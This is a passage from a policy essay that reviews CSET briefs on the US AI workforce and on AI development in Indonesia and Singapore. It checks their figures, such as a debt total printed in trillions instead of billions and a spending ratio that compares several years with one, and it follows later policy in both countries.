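The October 2021 recommendations, which Goode also co-wrote, apply the same broad approach to the whole country. Gehlhaus and colleagues define the AI workforce as occupations whose members are qualified to work in AI or on an AI team, or could do so with minor training. This workforce has two technical groups, one for product development and one for commercial support, so it includes compliance officers and sales engineers as well as software developers and electrical engineers.

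By this definition, the United States had 14 million AI workers in 2019, about 9 percent of everyone employed. The figure includes whole occupations because it is meant to measure how many people could move into AI work. It is a poor estimate of how many people were building AI systems.

They are more careful about shortages than many advocates of AI education, and expressly do not claim that there is a general one. Demand seemed to exceed supply for computer research scientists, the evidence was mixed for software developers and data scientists, and there was no sign of a gap for project managers or user experience designers. The ten companies they interviewed similarly said that top people with doctorates and "exceptional" software developers were hard to hire, but ordinary developers were not.

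They therefore set three goals: more American AI doctorates, a larger and more diverse supply of other technical workers, and basic AI literacy for everyone. They want a White House office to coordinate federal and state programs, and they ask Congress to pay for scholarships, teacher training, school AI labs and grants to poor and rural districts. For students heading for a doctorate, they propose fellowships that can compete with private-sector salaries.

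They also want more ways into AI work without a four-year degree. All the companies they interviewed required one for AI jobs, and none used certificates to choose candidates, partly because nobody could tell which certificates were good. The authors recommend that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, set standards for certificates with industry, and that the government change its own hiring rules to accept certificates and work samples. This addresses a problem the companies described, but it might fail if employers use degrees to judge general ability and persistence, which a better certificate wouldn't show.

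The package's main weakness is its size. It contains more than 20 proposals, most of them for Congress to fund, with no cost estimates or order of priority. The authors believe a policy with all of the elements would work best, which gives little help to a legislator who can fund only three or four.

### The job market since 2021

The market for new programmers has since become much worse. Recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering had an unemployment rate of about 7.1 percent, according to *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, an Associated Press analysis by Hollingsworth and Forster (2026). Graduates in philosophy and art history were more likely to have jobs. Part of the cause was that AI was doing more of the coding at large technology companies. Hiring had also fallen back after a surge during the pandemic, just as the many students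 who enrolled during the boom were graduating.

In fall 2026, enrollment in computer and information science fell by 12.4 percent at four-year colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent in graduate programs, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Over two years, it fell by 18.4 percent among undergraduates and 27.1 percent among graduate students, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026).

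Besides AI, The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) points to affordability and new limits on federal loans for graduate students as possible reasons for the decline in computing enrollment. These probably explain some of the graduate decline, since master's enrollment fell by 3.7 percent across all subjects. They don't explain the undergraduate decline very well. Total undergraduate enrollment rose slightly, and health majors at four-year colleges grew by 6.2 percent, so students seem to be avoiding computing in particular.

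Lower enrollment is evidence of what students expect, and only an indirect measure of how many workers employers need. It could even cause a shortage later, because students who choose another major now won't enter the job market as programmers in four years. But together with the unemployment figure, it makes a general shortage of junior programmers seem very unlikely.

The findings of Gehlhaus and colleagues hold up fairly well, because they had found only mixed evidence of a gap for software developers. Their clearest case of a shortage was at the top of the field, and the unemployment figure for recent graduates is weak evidence about demand for people with AI doctorates. Their advice to promote AI careers looks riskier now. They proposed a national advertising campaign for young people and parents, and a student who responded by starting a computing degree in fall 2022 would have graduated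 into the weak market of 2026. Colleges took a similar risk when they expanded their computing departments, and MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes that boom as turning to bust.

The cybersecurity vacancy figure is also dated. Goode and colleagues took it from CyberSeek in early 2022, when software job postings on Indeed peaked, as Hollingsworth and Forster note. Cybersecurity and software development are different markets, but a count from the peak of a hiring boom is a poor guide to openings in 2026.

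### Teaching AI to people who won't be programmers

Much of the case for teaching AI in schools never depended on coding jobs, so a weaker market for coders doesn't remove it. Gehlhaus and colleagues wanted AI literacy for everyone and wanted colleges to teach it in all majors, including AI ethics and governance. Nurses and loan officers may have to decide whether to trust an AI system's output, even if they never build such a system. The defense report gives a similar reason for training purchasing staff and managers, who have to judge whether AI suits a task before they spend money on it.

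Students outside computer science also seem to want AI skills. Colleges are expanding AI teaching to other majors as students look for skills that will help them find work, according to KSL's *At colleges, the AI boom means everyone wants to dabble*. Some employers want these skills too. Hollingsworth and Forster describe a Tulane University graduate who sent out hundreds of applications with little response, then got a job at a civil engineering firm that needed someone to promote AI inside the company. He had a computer science degree, though, so his story is better evidence of demand for AI skills outside the technology industry than of the value of a short general course.

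The stronger argument for broad teaching is that nobody can predict which technical jobs will exist when today's ten-year-olds start work. Learning how data can mislead, or how to check a confident answer, should stay useful longer than learning a particular programming language. Many of the camps and after-school programs Goode helped catalog taught coding, the part of the subject that AI now does best. Coding can still help children understand how computers work, but learning it no longer reliably leads to a job.

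## AI in Indonesia and Singapore

Goode's research on Southeast Asia also treats skilled workers as the scarcest part of a national AI effort. In their August 2021 brief, Goode and Kim describe Indonesia as a country with fast-growing technology companies and too few skilled workers, and urge the United States to help before China gains more influence there. In *Examining Singapore's AI Progress* (2023), Goode, Kim and Deng describe a similar shortage in Singapore, a richer country, but warn the United States not to use it against China. Both briefs are useful surveys of national programs, but each contains a monetary figure that is almost certainly wrong by a factor of a thousand, and several of the rankings are weaker evidence than they look.

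### How strong was Indonesia's AI sector?

Goode and Kim combined several measures of a national AI sector because they had no single one. Indonesia did well on startups, AI adoption and research publications, but badly on internet infrastructure, education and cybersecurity.

Indonesia had more than 2,100 startups, the fifth-highest number in the world, but only 99 of them focused on AI. The paper gives much more space to the country's "unicorns", startups worth over $1 billion, such as the ride-hailing and payments company Gojek and the online marketplace Tokopedia. Gojek used machine learning to set prices and detect fake orders, which is good evidence that an Indonesian company could use AI on a large scale. But investors may have been betting more on Indonesia's huge consumer market than on its AI.

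In a 2018 survey by the market research firm International Data Corporation, 24.6 percent of Indonesian organizations said they had integrated AI into their operations, compared with 17.1 percent in Thailand and 9.9 percent in Singapore. Goode and Kim conclude that Indonesia had the highest adoption rate in Southeast Asia, but they don't give the sample size or explain what counted as adoption. The result is also hard to reconcile with their later brief on Singapore, where they report that AI investment in 2019 was $68 per person in Singapore and $0.20 in Indonesia.

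Each brief features measures on which its country leads. The consulting firm Kearney expected AI to add more dollars to Indonesia's economy by 2030 than to any other in the region, but to add the largest percentage to Singapore's. Indonesia published 38,204 AI papers in five years, the most in Southeast Asia, while Singapore's researchers ranked first in the world in 2019 for citations adjusted by field.

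The evidence on education is less favorable. Only 9.3 percent of Indonesians over 25 had a bachelor's degree in 2018. This can't be compared directly with the 24.6 percent adoption rate, which measures organizations rather than adults, and a company can buy AI software without employing anyone who could build it. But the two figures are consistent with the authors' view that Indonesia is better at using AI than at producing it. Indonesia also fell from 54th in 2018 to 75th in 2020 in an international ranking of countries by their share of graduates in science and engineering, and its startups were poaching one another's staff.

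About 76 percent of Indonesians had internet access, but connecting some 6,000 inhabited islands is difficult, and Indonesia ranked 57th of 100 countries in an index of internet availability, affordability and usability. It also had the highest rate of malware in the Asia-Pacific region in 2019. In March 2020, attackers stole personal data from 91 million Tokopedia accounts. Goode and Kim point out that attackers can also tamper with the data used to train an AI system, or make the system less effective once it is running.

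### The $11 trillion debt

Goode and Kim say state-owned companies are partly to blame for Indonesia's slow progress on infrastructure because they dominate projects and push out private firms. They put the debt of state construction companies at more than $11 trillion in September 2020, citing a March 2021 note by Fitch Ratings. That figure is impossible, because Indonesia's economy produces a little over $1 trillion a year, and Goode and Kim give the 2021 national budget as $185 billion in the same brief.

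CSET presumably meant $11 billion. The four largest listed state builders owed about 130 trillion rupiah, or $8.6 billion, according to The Star's *Indonesia maps out plan for state builders with US$8.6 billion of debt* (2023). VOI's *Debt Of State-Owned Enterprises* gives 274.82 trillion rupiah for five companies in the first half of 2023, about $18 billion at the same exchange rate, but this covers all their liabilities. CSET made a similar mistake in the companion brief on Chinese and American schools, printing millions for billions. The error doesn't undermine the argument about state companies, which were in serious financial trouble by 2023, but a reader who took the figure literally would think Indonesia was bankrupt.

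### China, the United States and Indonesian AI

Chinese and American companies had invested heavily in Indonesian technology. The Chinese company Tencent led a $1.5 billion funding round for Gojek in 2018, and Google later led a $920 million round. Huawei agreed to train 100,000 Indonesians in cloud computing, AI and 5G, and Amazon planned three data centers costing nearly $3 billion.

Goode and Kim see government action as the main difference between Chinese and American involvement. Beijing backed its companies with high-level agreements, including a January 2021 memorandum on cybersecurity, its first with a foreign country. Washington relied more on private investment, existing exchanges and talks with ASEAN as a whole. More than 15,000 Indonesians were studying in China, compared with about 8,000 in the United States.

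The authors also report that Chinese investors provided 95 percent of the money invested in Indonesian startups in 2017. Their source came out that September, so it couldn't have covered the whole year, and a few very large deals can dominate such a total.

They worry that investment will give China control over information. Their best example is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which bought a majority stake in a popular Indonesian news app and filtered out stories critical of the Chinese government. Reuters reported the filtering, citing unnamed sources who said it lasted until mid-2020. The case is a good reason to worry about Chinese ownership of news services, but it is much weaker evidence about the minority stakes that Chinese companies held in online shops. The authors say in an endnote that minority stakes generally bring little influence.

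Their second concern is surveillance. Jakarta had connected more than 5,000 street cameras, and an Indonesian company, Nodeflux, supplied video analysis to the city and the national police. Goode and Kim fear that China will export more intrusive tools, along with security standards that discourage encryption. They want Indonesia to limit surveillance by government and business before the technology becomes ubiquitous. This is good advice, but Nodeflux's work suggests that Indonesia would need those limits even if China had no role in its AI sector.

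They acknowledge limits to Chinese influence. The share of Indonesians with a favorable view of China fell from 66 percent in 2014 to 36 percent in 2019, and the two countries had clashed over waters near the Natuna Islands.

### Young workers and American help

Goode and Kim advise the United States to invest in Indonesian talent and help Indonesia write rules on data privacy, surveillance and cybersecurity. American universities and community colleges could recruit at State Department education fairs, and Congress could expand academic exchanges to cover more work on emerging technology.

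Talent is a sensible priority because Indonesia's own AI strategy calls for more of it. But the programs the authors want to build on are very small. The Fulbright program for science and technology in Indonesia had $15 million in scholarships, or $7.50 for each of the about two million young Indonesians who enter the workforce each year. The authors also suggest that Indonesians trained in America could stay there or go home to work for American companies. Either would help the United States but might do little for Indonesian startups that already struggle to hire.

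In their article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goode and Kim focus on these young workers, most of whom had only a high school education and earned about $150 a month. They consider the foreign training programs far too small and put the main responsibility on Indonesia's government and technology companies. They leave out the warnings about Chinese censorship and surveillance, and present Huawei's training as just one of several foreign efforts to help.

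### Singapore's patents and public programs

The author note in the March 2023 Singapore brief calls Goode a former research analyst, so she had left CSET by then.

Singapore was the first country in Southeast Asia to publish a national AI strategy, in 2019. That year it also introduced a fast track for AI patents, which reduced the time from application to grant to less than six months, down from two to four years. Alibaba received a patent in three months. Goode and colleagues rank Singapore 12th in the world for AI patent applications, with 661, and fifth for growth in patents between 2017 and 2020.

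They think the fast track is already helping. That is plausible, but the growth figure starts two years before the fast track existed, and quicker approval can lead to earlier patents without more inventions. The two companies with the most patents both belonged to DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing group, so the numbers partly measure Singapore's appeal to foreign applicants.

Some of the other evidence is unreliable. The authors say a government job-matching service called JumpStart "has already improved job placements by 20 percent" since its launch in November 2021. They cite the government's announcement from that same month, MDDI's *Two New National AI Programmes Launched* (2021), which reports only that the service *could* raise placements by 20 percent, judging by an early pilot. (MDDI is Singapore's digital development ministry.)

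They also name a Chinese government foundation as the top funder of Singapore's AI research, with 4,396 papers, but they give the same number for Singapore's Ministry of Education. At least one figure is probably a copying error, so the claim about Chinese funding needs checking. Their evidence of research ties with China doesn't depend on that claim. About a third of Singapore's AI papers since 2010 had a coauthor in mainland China, and about a fifth had one in the United States.

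### Did Singapore spend 18 times as much?

Goode and colleagues calculate that Singapore's public spending on AI research, as a share of GDP, was about 18 times the US federal share. They give the US figure as a little over $1.5 million but must have meant billion, since the National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022) lists $1.578 billion in its main AI category for fiscal 2021. The misprint didn't affect the calculation, because using $1.5 million would have given a ratio of about 20,000.

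More seriously, they seem to have compared several years of Singapore's spending with one year of America's. Their S$680 million total for Singapore combines an initial S$500 million with an additional S$180 million. The S$500 million covered 2019 to 2023, according to The Star's *Singapore to invest RM3.3bil over five years to boost AI public research* (2026), and the S$180 million belonged to a research plan for 2021 to 2025. OpenGov Asia's *Singapore Government Commits Investment to Research, Innovation and Enterprise* (2020) describes that whole plan as S$25 billion over five years, or about 1 percent of GDP a year, which implies annual GDP of about S$500 billion.

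Singapore's full S$680 million is 0.136 percent of one year of its GDP, while the American $1.578 billion is about 0.007 percent of a $23 trillion economy. The ratio is about 20, close to the published 18. But if each part of Singapore's money is spread over five years, the total is S$136 million a year and the ratio falls to about four.

The American figure is probably too low as well. Civilian agencies had $1.5 billion for AI research in fiscal 2021, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration again looks to increase AI R&D funding at civilian agencies*, and the council's table lists another $517 million for the Defense Department. Including both reduces the ratio to about three, so Singapore still devoted a larger share of its economy to public AI research, but its lead was much smaller than the brief claims.

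### The Model AI Governance Framework

Singapore's data protection commission published the Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and revised it a year later. It is voluntary guidance for companies, based on the principles that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should be "human-centric", meaning that they protect people's well-being and safety.

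To apply these principles, companies are supposed to make specific staff responsible for AI, decide how much human involvement each decision needs, manage data and models to reduce bias, and tell customers how AI affects them. Depending on the risk, a person might approve every decision, supervise the system and step in when necessary, or leave it to run alone.

Goode and colleagues compare Singapore's framework with the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They find a lot of overlap, but the American document makes data privacy a core principle and calls for more oversight of surveillance. Singapore's framework has no separate section on privacy breaches and does not address AI surveillance. Singapore's data protection law covers companies but exempts public agencies, so the omission matters most for the government's own use of AI.

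The authors also note that Singapore uses "human-centric" loosely. Its Human-Centric AI Programme aims for systems that learn like humans, understand humans and explain themselves to humans. Learning from a few examples, as people do, is a technical goal and doesn't make a system more ethical.

Singapore's government has added practical tools, including AI Verify, which companies can use to test their systems, and Veritas, which helps banks check theirs for fairness. But the authors found no reports that let them measure whether companies follow the principles. Their conclusion that Singapore and the United States agree on AI ethics is therefore about published documents, as they partly admit by saying the two align "at least on paper".

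### The shortage of technology workers

The brief's main evidence of a talent shortage is that Singapore had 2,800 information and communications technology graduates in 2020 but expected to need 60,000 more technology workers through 2024. This again compares one year with several. At 2,800 a year, Singapore would produce 14,000 graduates from 2020 to 2024, or 23 percent of the number needed. The gap is still large, but the figures cover technology jobs in general, and immigrants and people changing careers can fill some of them.

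Goode and colleagues are skeptical of the training programs. The main AI apprenticeship took only 25 to 35 people at a time for nine months, and an introductory workshop lasted three hours, which is too short to train an engineer. A scheme for recruiting foreigners offered each eligible company up to ten work passes.

However, they leave out useful figures from the announcement they cite for JumpStart. According to MDDI, more than 5,000 professionals had improved their skills through one AI program in three years, and about 180 engineers had completed apprenticeships. Another program had trained more than 10,000 adults and placed them in technology jobs since 2016. These are government figures, and they don't show how many people would have found such jobs anyway. Still, retraining workers seems to have been contributing much more than the apprenticeships.

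Goode and her co-authors recommend talent exchanges between the United States and Singapore, joint work on AI ethics in international bodies, and closer cooperation on cybersecurity. They also want the United States to learn from Singapore's AI Makerspace, which gives companies access to datasets and tools, as it builds a similar national resource for researchers. Their advice to learn from Singapore's training programs is less convincing because, as they explain, nobody knows how well those programs work, though they sensibly suggest monitoring the results first.

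### A change of view?

Goode and Kim wanted Washington to "guide" Indonesia's AI development. But less than two years later, they and Deng advised against enlisting Singapore in the rivalry with China and predicted that Singapore would resist.

This is partly because Singapore had money, working institutions and its own rules for AI, while Indonesia had no agency to oversee the technology and no comprehensive data protection law. Indonesia was still writing its rules, which made it more open to Chinese or American influence.

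But neutrality can't be the explanation, because both countries wanted it. The Indonesia brief opens with an Indonesian ambassador saying that the country does not want to choose between China and the United States. If neutrality is a good reason not to treat Singapore as an instrument, it is also a good reason not to treat Indonesia as one.

The authors also changed their tone on Chinese companies. They described Huawei's work in Indonesia as a possible source of dependence. Writing about Singapore, they reported that the Chinese company iFlytek had supplied language-learning products to 94 percent of schools, but said only that the United States must take the presence of Chinese companies into account.

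Their goals changed less. The Singapore brief still contrasts Singapore's approach favorably with Chinese surveillance, and says talent exchanges are especially important because China already has them. In the Indonesia brief, the authors already hoped to assure Indonesians that America had motives besides rivalry with China. The most likely explanation is that they became more cautious about how Washington should pursue its interests, but still thought it was competing for influence.

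### Later policy in both countries

Indonesia passed its data protection law in 2022, a year after Goode and Kim described the bill as stalled. Lawmakers had disagreed over whether to create an independent regulator or leave oversight to the communications ministry. The law provides for an agency outside the ministry, but one that answers to the president. The ministry issued voluntary AI ethics guidance in December 2023 and was still consulting on a national AI roadmap in August 2025.

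American policy experts still often discuss Indonesia in terms of competition with China. In its announcement for the April 2025 event *Countering China's Digital Silk Road*, the Washington think tank CNAS called the country perhaps the most critical "swing" state in the region.

The United States and Singapore moved closer to what the 2023 brief recommended. At a dialogue on critical and emerging technologies in October 2023, they agreed to form a group on AI governance. By then, their agencies had also mapped AI Verify against the main American framework for managing AI risks. The brief probably had little influence on these steps, because the two governments had already promised in October 2022 to make their AI frameworks compatible.

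Singapore replaced its 2019 AI strategy with a second one in 2023. In January 2026 it committed more than S$1 billion to public AI research from 2025 to 2030, according to MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026). At about S$200 million a year, this is roughly twice the annual rate of the first S$500 million. The plan funds research on responsible and general-purpose AI, and training for people from pre-university students to faculty. This longer-term training addresses one of the brief's main criticisms, that short courses and small apprenticeships could not produce enough specialists.
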